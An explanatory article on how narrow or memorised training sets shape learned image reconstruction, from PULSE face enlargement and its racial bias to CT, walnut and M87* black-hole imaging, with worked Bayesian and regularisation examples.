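# Overfitting and memorisation in image reconstruction: when the output reflects the training set more than the input

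## Why part of a reconstructed image has to be guessed

Image reconstruction computes a picture from measurements that record an object only indirectly or incompletely. A CT scanner, for example, records how much X-ray radiation passes through a body from many directions, and software turns those readings into a cross-section. In most reconstruction tasks, more than one picture fits the measurements, so the method has to select one. Many current methods do this with a model trained on example images. If the examples were few, or all of one kind, the method can return a sharp and plausible picture whose content comes from the examples rather than the object. Researchers call this problem overfitting, memorisation or hallucination (a realistic feature in a reconstruction that is absent from the object imaged), among other names.

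The problem is easy to see in face super-resolution, which produces a large, sharp portrait from a very small one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarged portraits from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, so each pixel of the input had to become 4,096 pixels of output.

PULSE searches for a large picture that matches the small one when shrunk, rather than sharpening the small one. It searches the outputs of StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a face, which researchers at NVIDIA had trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr. PULSE starts from a random list, generates the face, shrinks it and compares the result with the input. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this a hundred times, which takes about five seconds. A different starting list leads to a different face, and Menon and colleagues show visibly different faces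 that all shrink to the same small image.

In June 2020 an easy-to-run version of PULSE spread online, and someone gave it a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama. It produced the face of a white man. Small pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came back as white-looking faces, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported that PULSE's creators stressed that it makes faces of imaginary people and does not recover the original.

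Observers disagreed about the cause. The creators thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, though they allowed for other factors. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search instead, because starting it from different random points, with the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated Obama, produced more varied faces. In a revised version of the paper, Menon and colleagues tested several explanations. Their first public code had returned a face even when the search found no good match, so they checked whether matches were harder to find for some groups. PULSE found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic faces. It found matches less often for white faces than for most other groups, so this could hardly be the main cause. Using more random starts also made no apparent difference in their tests. That left the generator. In an earlier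 analysis that they cite, 72.6% of a sample of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. These findings don't refute Klingemann, because a generator may be able to produce a certain face but do so rarely, and a search that returns a single match will mostly return common faces.

### What the measurement leaves open

Enlarging a face is an inverse problem, the task of recovering an unknown image from measurements it produced, when the measurements alone do not fix the answer. CT reconstruction is another, and Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, write it in the standard form:

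y = A x + noise

Here x is the unknown image and y is the measurement. A is the forward model, the known rule that turns an image into the measurement it would produce. In PULSE, A shrinks the image.

Suppose A averages blocks of four pixels. A block with the brightnesses 10, 20, 30 and 40 gives 25, and so does a uniform block of 25s. The two blocks differ by the pattern −15, −5, 5, 15, which averages to zero. Patterns like this make up the null space of A, the set of changes to an image that leave the measurements unchanged. In PULSE's biggest enlargement, each colour channel has 256 measurements for 1,048,576 unknown pixel values, so the null space contains at least 1,048,320 independent patterns. No calculation on y alone can recover how strongly each pattern was present in the original image, even if the measurements contain no noise.

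Something else has to supply them, and that is the job of the prior: what a method assumes about which images are likely before it sees the measurement. Bayes' rule combines the two sources of information:

posterior p(x | y) ∝ likelihood p(y | x) × prior p(x)

The likelihood is the probability of obtaining the measurement y if x were the true image. It is high for images with good data consistency, meaning that the measurement they would have produced matches the actual one to within the noise. Combining the likelihood with the prior gives the posterior distribution over images. If two images differ only by a null-space pattern, their likelihoods are identical, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however low the noise is. Checking data consistency therefore cannot distinguish the two images.

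In PULSE the prior is the range of faces that StyleGAN can generate. Much later work takes its prior from a diffusion model, a generative model trained to estimate clean images from noisy ones. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and applies this denoising repeatedly, at lower and lower noise levels. When reconstructing an image from a measurement, each step also includes a correction towards data consistency. Leong and Traonmilin (2025), in *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors*, give one such update in which the correction is Aᵀ(Ax − y), which involves only what A can measure. The denoiser's contribution is multiplied by I − AᵀA, which for a suitably normalised A removes everything measured and leaves only the null-space component, so the trained model fills in the part of the image that was not measured.

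The problem seen in PULSE persists in newer models. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, show a widely used guided diffusion method adding part of a pair of eyeglasses and some detail around the mouth to a blurred face, though nothing in the blurred image indicated either. In their analysis, such content can enter during the denoising step, before the correction towards the measurement takes effect.

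### When the answer fits the noise

The null space would be a problem even with perfect instruments. Noise adds another, because many forward models also weaken some patterns without removing them, and noise can then hide them. For example, blurring a photograph may reduce fine stripes to faint variations in grey. The singular values of A are the factors by which it scales each of a set of independent patterns. A pattern with a singular value close to zero is almost in the null space.

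Suppose, for example, that an image has just two components and A has the singular values 1 and 0.01, so that it leaves the first component unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01. If the true image is (1, 0.2), the instrument would read (1, 0.002) without noise. Noise adds 0.01 to each reading, so the actual measurement is (1.01, 0.012). Plain inversion divides each reading by its singular value and returns (1.01, 1.2). The error is 0.01 in the first component and 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 in the second, which is five times the second component's true value.

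The inverted answer fits the measurement perfectly, while the true image misses both readings by 0.01. This is overfitting to noise, because the method has reproduced the random error in one measurement as if it were part of the image. The same problem is worse in larger reconstructions. Embree (2025), in *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, blurred a signal of 500 points and added noise at a relative level of one part in 100,000, too little to notice on a plot. Inversion produced a result that did not usefully resemble the original. With a blurred barcode of 570 points, the computer's rounding errors alone produced values more than 100 times too large.

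One remedy is to penalise large values in the image. The method minimises ‖Ax − y‖² + λ²‖x‖² instead of the misfit ‖Ax − y‖² alone, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Embree shows that the method then multiplies each reading by σ/(σ² + λ²) instead of 1/σ, where σ is the singular value. The two factors are nearly equal when σ is much larger than λ. As σ goes to zero, 1/σ grows without limit, while the penalised factor goes to zero.

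Early stopping has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. The classical Landweber iteration starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds a correction Aᵀ(y − Ax). If the largest singular value is 1, a component reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − σ²)ᵏ of its plain-inversion value after k steps (Drum, Nagy and Onisk, 2025, *Projected iterated Tikhonov regularization in low precision*). A component with σ = 1 reaches its full value in one step. One with σ = 0.01 reaches about 1% of it after 100 steps and 63% after 10,000. For the example, these formulas give the following results.

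| Method | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| True image | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Plain inversion | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Landweber, 100 steps | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Landweber, 1,800 steps | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Landweber, 50,000 steps | 1.01 | 1.19 |

Both the penalty and the stop at 100 steps cut the contribution of noise to the second component from 1 to about 0.01, but they also suppress the signal. The answer of 0.01 is close to zero because the penalty pulls values towards zero and the iteration starts from an empty image. If the true second component had been 1, the penalised answer would still have been only 0.02. The prior's guess here is zero, which a learned prior replaces with content taken from the training images.

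The row for 1,800 steps is, in a sense, a success. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) describes the general behaviour, which mathematicians call semi-convergence: as the iteration proceeds, the missing part of the signal shrinks and the contribution of noise grows. The paper's rough rule is to stop when the two are about equal. In the example, both are about 0.17 near step 1,800, and they cancel because they have opposite signs. But the measurement alone isn't enough to identify that step, because the fit to the data keeps improving up to step 50,000 and beyond.

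### A network without a training set

Neural networks can go through the same sequence. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used a convolutional network, which builds a picture by applying small filters across it, without training it on any collection of images. They set its roughly two million parameters to random values, gave it a fixed random input, and adjusted the parameters until the output, after passing through the forward model, matched one degraded picture.

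A network of that size can eventually reproduce almost any image, including pure noise, but in the experiments it reproduced natural images much sooner. After 2,400 steps on a heavily JPEG-compressed picture, it had reproduced most of the image without the blocky artefacts. By 50,000 steps it had overfitted to the damaged input. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) found the same difference in speed with other convolutional networks and supported it with a theoretical analysis of a simple one.

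The mathematics of the previous example partly explains this. Arridge and colleagues show that, for very wide networks and ordinary gradient descent, training resembles a Landweber iteration in which the network's architecture determines which patterns appear early. Smooth, large-scale patterns tend to appear early, while noise mostly does not. The explanation is only partial because practitioners nearly always use a different optimiser, Adam, for which the approximation no longer holds.

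Arridge and colleagues used the deep image prior to reconstruct a walnut from real CT measurements taken at 60 angles. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a loss of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. The score peaked at 28.58 dB at step 1,282. By the end of the run it had fallen to 17.55 dB, almost thirteen times the squared error, even though the fit to the measurements had kept improving. Adding a penalty on abrupt changes in brightness raised the final score to 26.32 dB. Using an automatic stopping rule instead of the penalty gave 26.10 dB.

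Better stopping rules need information that the fit has not used. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, begin with an ideal case in which there is a second copy of the same picture with independent noise. On average, the squared difference between the network's output and this second copy equals the true squared error plus the noise variance, which is constant, so the step with the smallest difference is very nearly the best step at which to stop. A second copy is seldom available, so they construct substitutes. One is to hide about 2% of the pixels from the fit and check the output at those pixels. Another is to compare one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy picture. On four collections of colour photographs, the colour-channel check scored on average between 0.16 and 0.71 dB below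 the best achievable score, compared with 0.64 to 3.15 dB below for a rule based on fluctuations in the output.

A second measurement of the same image helps identify noise, because the noise differs between the two. But if both measurements come through the same forward model, the second provides no evidence about the null space, because a wrong guess there doesn't affect how well the reconstruction fits either one.

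### Three failures called overfitting

So far, overfitting has meant fitting the noise in a single measurement. This can happen without a training set, as it does with the deep image prior. Ulyanov and colleagues point out that their method cannot invent fine detail as trained generators do, because it has no information about any other high-resolution image. It therefore could not have turned the image of Obama into one of the faces from Flickr.

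In memorisation, a model stores individual training images closely enough to reproduce them, so a reconstruction may contain a particular picture from the training set. This is closest to the textbook meaning of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind.

A model can also learn only one kind of image if its training set is narrow, covering only a small part of the range of images the method may be used on. Such a model may produce endless new, well-made faces without having stored a single picture, but nearly all of them will be of the sort it was trained on. People call this overfitting because here too the output reflects the training data more than it should. In the strict statistical sense it is not, since the model does equally well on training images and on new images from the same source.

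The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set, a portion of the data that the developers keep back from training. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* applies this idea to image generators by measuring how closely a generator can reproduce unseen images from the same distribution as its training images. A model that has only stored its training images will do poorly, because the test images are not among them. But a model with a narrow training set will pass, because the test images are narrow in the same way and include few or none of the kinds of image on which the model fails. If one test image in a hundred is of a neglected kind, an error ten times as large on that image as on the others raises the average error by only 9%.

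Menon and colleagues tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Human raters gave PULSE's faces an average of 3.60 out of 5, against 3.74 for the real photographs. The researchers write that they noticed the bias on photographs outside this test set. The test portraits came from a different collection than StyleGAN's training portraits, but using them did not correct for the training set's skew. The researchers told Vice that CelebA, the collection behind CelebA HQ, is nearly 90% white. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test for this situation was astounding, given that people of colour are hardly an edge case.

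Testing a network on images from a different source than its training data can reveal weaknesses that a held-out set from the same source does not. Menon and colleagues trained competing super-resolution networks on the Flickr portraits and tested them on CelebA HQ, and the results were blurry and distorted. They then retrained those networks on CelebA HQ for a fair comparison, and the weakness no longer showed.

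### What a stronger prior buys

A stronger prior holds the result closer to the images it makes probable. This suppresses more noise but also gives the training set more influence over the result, so weakening the prior to reduce that influence lets in more noise. The balance in a given case depends on the noise and on how closely the training images resemble each other.

Menon and colleagues gave PULSE small portraits that they had degraded with noise or motion blur. When shrunk, the faces it returned were close to the clean small portraits, not the degraded ones. The researchers explain that PULSE can return only realistic faces, and a realistic face does not shrink to a noisy picture. But the same restriction means that PULSE will also tend to remove real facial features that StyleGAN seldom or never produces, much as it removes noise.

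The benefit extends beyond faces. In the walnut experiment, Arridge and colleagues also combined the deep image prior with a denoising network trained beforehand on other images. The best version peaked at 30.98 dB and ended at 30.97 dB, while the deep image prior alone had dropped to 17.55 dB by the end. Training on other images improved the reconstruction and practically removed the need to stop early.

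The drawbacks appear when the object lies outside what the model can produce. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* describes an earlier experiment in which the result had to be an exact output of the generator. Adding measurements improved the reconstruction up to a point and then stopped helping, presumably because the true image was not among the possible outputs. In the paper's own tests, allowing small departures from the generator's outputs gave more consistent results than forbidding them. But the constraints can also be too loose. When Menon and colleagues loosened the constraints on StyleGAN further than in their final method, they generally got unrealistic faces or pictures that were not faces.

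A reconstructed image's appearance is a poor guide to whether the prior was too strong. PULSE's enlarged portraits scored better than the real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness (2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better).

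## How a narrow training set outweighs a measurement

PULSE could return only faces that StyleGAN generates. Most later methods are less rigid and weigh the training images against the measurement, and either can dominate the result. The arithmetic is simplest for a one-pixel image.

### The one-pixel case

Suppose a method has to estimate the brightness x of a single pixel. Across the training images, this pixel has an average brightness m and a standard deviation s, and its values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). That curve is the prior. The instrument reads y, which is x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of g. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior:

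p(x | y) ∝ exp(−(y − x)²/2g²) × exp(−(x − m)²/2s²)

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is again a quadratic in x, so the posterior is another Gaussian. Its centre lies where the exponent peaks, at the x for which (y − x)/g² = (x − m)/s². Solving for x gives the estimate, and the coefficient of x² gives the spread:

estimate = (s²y + g²m)/(s² + g²)

reported spread = sg/√(s² + g²)

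The estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the training average. The reading's weight is s²/(s² + g²), where s is the standard deviation of the training images and g is that of the noise. This weight is small when the training images vary much less than the noise does. The number of training images does not appear in the formula, so a million nearly identical images have the same effect as a hundred with the same average and spread.

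In this example, the training average is 0, and the true brightness and the reading are both 1. The table compares a narrow prior with a wide one.

| Data | Narrow prior (s = 0.1) | Wide prior (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, noise 0.2 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.20 |
| One reading, noise 0.4 | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.86 ± 0.37 |
| Average of 100 readings, noise 0.2 each | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| No reading | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 1.00 |

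In the first row, the narrow prior gives an error of 0.8, about nine times the reported spread. The wide prior gives an error of 0.04, well inside its spread. The narrow prior's result looks more precise, but the instrument and the reading are the same in both columns, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the training set. The narrow prior's spread would still be 0.09 if the reading were 100, because the formula for the spread doesn't contain the reading, y.

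Doubling the noise nearly doubles the wide prior's spread, but it raises the narrow prior's spread only from 0.089 to 0.097 and moves that prior's estimate further towards the training average. Averaging a hundred readings does help. It cuts the noise to 0.02 and brings the narrow prior's estimate to 0.96, although the error is still about twice the reported spread.

The last row describes a component in the null space. The method returns the training average and spread for it, and with the narrow prior the truth lies ten spreads from that average. In the first row, the estimate differs from the reading by four times the noise, which at least warns of a problem. The null-space component has no reading to compare with the estimate, so a good fit to the data is a limited check.

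Diffusion priors, though not Gaussian, show the same dependence on the amount of data. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) used a prior learned only from handwritten zeros for CT reconstructions of all the digits. The prior improved on a standard reconstruction without one even for the other digits, but it helped zeros much more. The difference was especially large with 11 viewing angles, the setting with the least data.

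### Training on older reconstructions

A training set can be narrow in the null space even when nobody chose a narrow subject. True images are scarce in seismic and medical imaging, so developers often train on archived images reconstructed by an older method. In *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026) worked out what a model learns from such an archive.

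The penalised method of the previous section returns zero for every null-space component, so a model that perfectly fits an archive of its results learns a spread of zero in those components. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove a general version for any method that stores one best reconstruction per measurement by minimising a misfit plus a penalty. The penalty determines the unmeasured part once the measured part is known, so the archive implies certainty about something that varies. If the archive instead stores random draws from the older method's posterior, the new model reproduces that method's assumption about the null space unchanged, and adding more measurements from the same instrument doesn't correct it.

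They also calculate how often a nominal 95% interval contains the truth in the Gaussian case. If the inherited spread is s, the true spread is s*, and the interval has the right centre, the probability is 2Φ(1.96 s/s*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 67% when the inherited spread is half the true one, and to 16% when it is a tenth.

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad tested the theory on simulated seismic imaging and groundwater flow, where they knew the true images. They trained one model on older-style reconstructions and a matching one on true images. The first model's intervals contained the truth less often in components the instrument measured weakly or not at all than in those it measured well, while the second model showed almost no such gap. The first model's gap was large for groundwater, where the instrument cannot measure some components at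 all, and smaller for seismic imaging, where it measures them weakly. Nobody could have detected this difference in field data, because the true images are unknown.

### One black hole and four training sets

Choosing a training set is especially hard for images of black holes, since nobody has a true picture of one. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes spread across the globe, observed M87*, the supermassive black hole in the galaxy M87, on four days in April 2017. In *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (2024), Feng, Bouman and Freeman reconstructed images from those observations with one method and four different priors.

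Each pair of telescopes measures the strength and phase of one wave pattern in the image. The pairs cover only a sparse set of patterns, and each telescope adds its own errors. If telescope i shifts the phase by φᵢ, the pair i and j records an error of φᵢ − φⱼ. Adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes cancels these errors, because (φᵢ − φⱼ) + (φⱼ − φₖ) + (φₖ − φᵢ) = 0. A ratio of strengths among four telescopes cancels the errors in strength. Feng and colleagues used only these combinations, called closure quantities. Closure quantities discard some information, including the total brightness, which the researchers had to fix separately.

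The four diffusion models had the following training sets:

- **CIFAR-10:** 45,000 small greyscale pictures of everyday objects and animals.
- **CelebA:** 160,000 celebrity faces.
- **GRMHD:** 100,000 images from simulations of magnetised gas flowing around a black hole. They typically show a thin ring with wisps.
- **RIAF:** 9,070 images from a simpler model of the gas flow, which produces plain crescents.

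Feng and colleagues rank CIFAR-10 as the weakest set of assumptions, GRMHD as stronger and RIAF as the strongest. They included the faces to test assumptions that are strong and probably wrong. For each prior, they trained a second network to produce images that were probable under both the prior and the measurement, then drew 128 images from it. They reported the spread among those images as the uncertainty.

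They first simulated observations of eight known images. The table gives the average correlation between the reconstructions and the true image, after shifting them into alignment. A perfect match scores 1.

| True image | CIFAR-10 | GRMHD | RIAF | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Crescent | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Double source | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
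| Disk | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Ellipse | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Point and ellipse | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| GRMHD simulation 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GRMHD simulation 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The GRMHD prior did best on all four ring-like sources and badly on the other four, where it tended to put a thin ring in the middle of the image. On the double source it scored 0.49, against 0.94 for CIFAR-10, yet the two fitted the data about equally well. Feng and colleagues measured the fit by χ², the average squared mismatch in units of the expected noise, where a value near 1 is good. For the double source, χ² was 0.96 for the phases and 0.77 for the strengths with CIFAR-10, and 1.00 and 0.81 with GRMHD. Across all the sources, they saw no apparent relation between the fit to the data and the correlation with the truth.

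The 128 GRMHD reconstructions of the double source also agreed with each other, as their correlation scores had a standard deviation of only 0.028. They clustered tightly around a wrong answer, as in the one-pixel result but on a larger scale. For the same source, the face prior produced two separate groups of images, one of which matched the truth well. Its average score was lower than GRMHD's, but the spread of its images gave some warning of the problem.

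RIAF's 0.93 on the double source shows that a strong prior doesn't always fail on an object outside the subject it was trained on. A general training set isn't neutral either. CIFAR-10 contains many horizontal and vertical edges, from cars, horizons and the legs of standing animals, and the CIFAR-10 prior gave the smooth crescent a square corner. The corner disappeared when Feng and colleagues warped the training pictures to break up the straight lines.

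They also split the GRMHD collection into two halves and trained a separate model on each. The average reconstructions were generally very similar, so the ring did not depend on a particular set of 50,000 images, and the bias can arise without the model copying any one of them. But both halves come from the same simulations, so their agreement is no evidence that the simulations cover the true image.

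### What survived the change of prior

On the real M87* data, all four priors produced a ring on all four days, including the two priors whose training sets contained no black holes. Feng and colleagues call this strong evidence that the measurements contain a ring-like structure. They suggest that the prior trained on faces fit the ring by drawing an eye.

Other face-like details were most noticeable on 10 April, the day with the fewest observations. On three of the days the face prior again produced two groups of images. The exception was 11 April, when the telescopes covered the most wave patterns.

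Stronger priors produced lower uncertainty estimates. Of the other three, CIFAR-10 gave the highest estimates and RIAF the lowest. CIFAR-10's estimate was also highest on 10 April, as it should be with so little data, while the GRMHD and RIAF estimates were no higher than on the other days. In the one-pixel table, the narrow prior's spread also hardly changed when the noise doubled.

The researchers then measured the rings, and the table shows the results for 6 April. Diameter and width are in microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond), and orientation is the direction of the brighter side.

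| Feature | CIFAR-10 | GRMHD | RIAF | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 42.6 ± 2.3 | 41.7 ± 8.1 |
| Orientation (degrees) | 170 ± 13 | 150 ± 15 | 152 ± 17 | 157 ± 18 |
| Asymmetry of brightness | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.07 |
| Width | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 19.7 ± 4.2 | 15.1 ± 6.6 |
| Brightness of centre relative to ring | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |

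Diameter, orientation and asymmetry agreed within the error bars. The diameters also match the 42 ± 3 that *Constraining the jet base emission of M87* (La Bella, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) cites from the 2017 observations. Width and central brightness depended on the prior. For central brightness, the GRMHD prior gave 0.02 ± 0.01 and the RIAF prior gave 0.25 ± 0.03. Both results came from the same data, but their ranges are far apart, so at least one error bar is far too small.

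Agreement between priors is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. The GRMHD training rings had diameters of 35 to 48 microarcseconds, so that prior could hardly have produced a very different value. The CIFAR-10 prior's value of 41.2 microarcseconds is stronger evidence, because nothing in the CIFAR-10 pictures favours a ring of that size. But all four training sets consisted of compact, centred objects in a frame 128 microarcseconds wide, and in the simulated tests all four priors made a symmetric ring slightly asymmetric. Changing the prior can also serve as a routine test, but it reveals only errors that differ between priors.

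With every prior except RIAF, the reconstructions contained some light southwest of the ring, especially on 5 and 6 April. Feng and colleagues classed this feature as dependent on the prior. It remains in dispute because either the other priors added the light or RIAF was too narrow to include it.

In *When the Prior Is Wrong*, Wang and Bouman (2026) tested the second possibility by extending a GRMHD prior. They added compact patches of light to the simulated images and let the method infer the patches' strength from the data. For M87*, the inferred strength was higher than for about 95% or more of 64 simulated GRMHD observations on three of the days, and 89% on the fourth. The extra light appeared in the southwest on all four days. The same test for an elliptical ring was inconclusive because the telescopes are not very sensitive to that change.

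Better measurements may settle the matter. La Bella and colleagues explain that the 2017 and 2018 arrays lacked the short and intermediate distances between telescopes needed to reliably detect faint light outside the ring. The 2021 array added shorter distances, and the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration has since reported emission from the black hole's jet outside the ring. One analysis of the 2021 data places a faint component roughly 300 microarcseconds west and 100 south of the ring's centre. That is well outside the frame of the four-prior experiment, so it doesn't confirm the patch in the 2017 images.

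A prior can also be scored by its model evidence, which is the probability that the prior and the forward model together assigned to the actual measurement in advance. For one pixel, this is the height at y of a Gaussian with mean m and variance s² + g². In the first row of the one-pixel table, the wide prior's evidence is about 3,000 times the narrow prior's. If the reading had been 0, the narrow prior's evidence would have been nearly five times the wide prior's, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many readings that did not occur.

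Wang and Bouman (2026), in *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection*, estimated the evidence for five priors using the M87* data of 6 April. All five produced images with χ² of about 1. GRMHD had the highest evidence, followed by general space images, faces, handwritten zeros and RIAF. Wang and Bouman attribute RIAF's ranking below faces, even though it models black-hole physics, to its narrowness. The M87* data were fairly typical for the GRMHD prior, with evidence 0.81 standard deviations below the average for simulated GRMHD observations. This is compatible with their later finding of extra light, since a prior can be broadly suitable and still omit a faint feature.

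### When a bedroom model can restore a face

The one-pixel formula also predicts that a poor prior matters little when the data are good. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, where they restored photographs of faces with a diffusion model trained only on images of bedrooms.

They also weakened the model by running it for three denoising steps instead of the usual hundreds or more. On its own, the model then produces only a crude sketch of a bedroom. Their method searches for starting noise from which the model generates an image that fits the measurement. It decides when to stop by checking hidden pixels, as one of the stopping rules for the deep image prior does. In the first few rounds, the picture looks like a bedroom, with straight edges and box shapes, then gradually turns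 into the face.

In the main test, Jia and colleagues removed 70% of the pixels at random and added weak noise (standard deviation 0.01). Across 100 faces, the bedroom model averaged 32.76 dB. A standard method called diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), using a full 1,000-step model trained on faces, averaged 31.98 dB.

That comparison changes the reconstruction method as well as the training set. With the three-step method, a face model scored 33.78 dB, so training on bedrooms instead lowered the score by about 1 dB, equivalent to 26% more squared error. DPS did slightly better on a measure of perceptual similarity (0.14 against 0.17, where lower is better). The three-step method also uses more computation by default. When Jia and colleagues limited it to about the same number of model evaluations as DPS, it scored 31.86 dB with a face model, against 32.27 dB for DPS. The result therefore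 shows that the wrong training set can do little harm under these conditions, not that a bedroom model is better for faces.

Part of their explanation concerns the amount of data. They model the prior as a collection of M candidate images with different weights. Each measured value multiplies a candidate's probability by a factor that depends on how well the candidate fits, so the effect compounds with the number of measurements, while the prior's weight enters only once. If no weight exceeds another by more than a factor of C, and the best candidate beats every other by a margin of at least δ per measurement, the probability of choosing a wrong candidate is at most

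C × M × exp(−δ × number of measurements)

With 70% of its pixels missing, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels still provides about 59,000 values. Enlarging a picture 16-fold in each direction to the same size starts from only 768 values. If δ were 0.1 in both cases, the exponent would be about −5,900 in the first and −77 in the second. If the prior favoured the wrong candidate by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, the measurement would outweigh it in the first case but not in the second. The theorem requires every candidate to have some weight, so it does not apply if the prior excludes the true image, as a generator like StyleGAN may.

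Bedrooms and faces are also alike at small scales. The brightnesses of adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.96 in images from the three-step bedroom model and 0.98 in images from a 20-step face model. At a distance of 32 pixels, the correlations are 0.31 and 0.35. In a Gaussian model, an exact reading of one pixel multiplies the uncertainty about another by √(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. With the bedroom figures, reading an adjacent pixel cuts the uncertainty to 26% of its original value, while reading one 32 pixels away cuts it only to 95%.

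When 70% of the pixels are missing at random, about 94% of the missing pixels have at least one measured pixel among their eight neighbours. The model therefore mainly has to supply local smoothness, which it can learn from images of bedrooms nearly as well as from images of faces. Training still helps, as an untrained network scored 29.09 dB on the same task, almost 4 dB below the bedroom model.

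In *The information content of optical intensity interferometry*, Dalal, Dai and Browning (2026) trained a prior on artificial stars with simple round spots, which they describe as significantly unrealistic. They then simulated measurements that record the strengths of the wave patterns but not their phases. With negligible noise, the method still recovered real images of the Sun's surface.

The advantage shrinks or disappears when the measurements have large gaps or a lot of noise. The following table lists scores, in decibels, from Jia and colleagues. The reconstruction method stays the same and only the model's training set changes.

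| Task | Matched model | Mismatched model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches, 70% of pixels missing at random | 24.93 | 23.56 | 1.4 |
| Churches, a box covering 9% of the image missing | 25.28 | 22.42 | 2.9 |
| Churches, a box covering 36% missing | 17.27 | 15.35 | 1.9 |
| Faces, 70% missing at random, noise 0.01 | 33.78 | 32.62 | 1.2 |
| Faces, 70% missing at random, noise 1 | 20.52 | 16.88 | 3.6 |
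| Black-hole imaging | 24.15 | 20.10 | 4.1 |

Reconstructing churches with the face model instead of the matched model lost twice as many decibels when a box covering 9% of the image was missing as when 70% of the pixels were missing at random. The position of the missing pixels mattered more than their number, because the middle of a box has no measured pixels nearby. The loss was smaller with the largest box, but only because the matched model's results had also deteriorated badly. The face model filled that box in the church image with something resembling a face. It also began to produce face-like structures when it enlarged tiny pictures of churches 16-fold.

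Black-hole imaging showed the largest loss. Its mismatched model came from a different physical problem, the scattering of waves by an object. With DPS instead of the three-step method, the score fell from 26.15 to 18.06 dB, a more than sixfold increase in squared error. Jia and colleagues suggest that images from different scientific fields may share less small-scale structure than photographs do, so a mismatched model would contribute less between the measured points.

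## What happens when the model has stored its training images

The theorem behind the bedroom experiment treats the prior as a list of candidate images, from which the best fit can be identified with enough measurements. A model that has memorised its training set is effectively a list of only the training images, which almost never include the true image. In *On the role of memorization in learned priors for geophysical inverse problems*, Siahkoohi and Sabeddu (2026) worked out what a reconstruction consists of in this case.

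### Reconstruction as a lookup

Developers train most generative models by maximum likelihood or something close to it, which means adjusting the model to make the training images as probable as possible. If the model can represent any distribution, the highest likelihood comes from putting a probability of 1/N on each of the N training images and none anywhere else. Real networks often stop short of this.

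Any image outside the list has a prior probability of zero, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability is also zero, however well it fits the data. On the list, the factor 1/N is the same for every image and cancels. The posterior therefore consists of the same N images with new weights:

wₙ ∝ exp(−‖F(xₙ) − y‖²/2g²)

Here xₙ is the nth training image and F is the forward model, while y and g are the measurement and the noise level, as before. The weights add up to 1. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu call this posterior a lookup table, because reconstructing an image means finding the stored image that best fits the data. The reported uncertainty then reflects only which stored images fit, and doesn't account for other forms the object could have.

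Suppose an image has two pixels and the instrument reads only the first, with a noise level of 0.1. The true image is (0.3, 0.1) and the reading is 0.3. The model has stored three images.

| Stored image | Misfit in the first pixel | exp(−misfit²/2g²) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.00000000002 | 0% |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.607 | 98.2% |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.011 | 1.8% |

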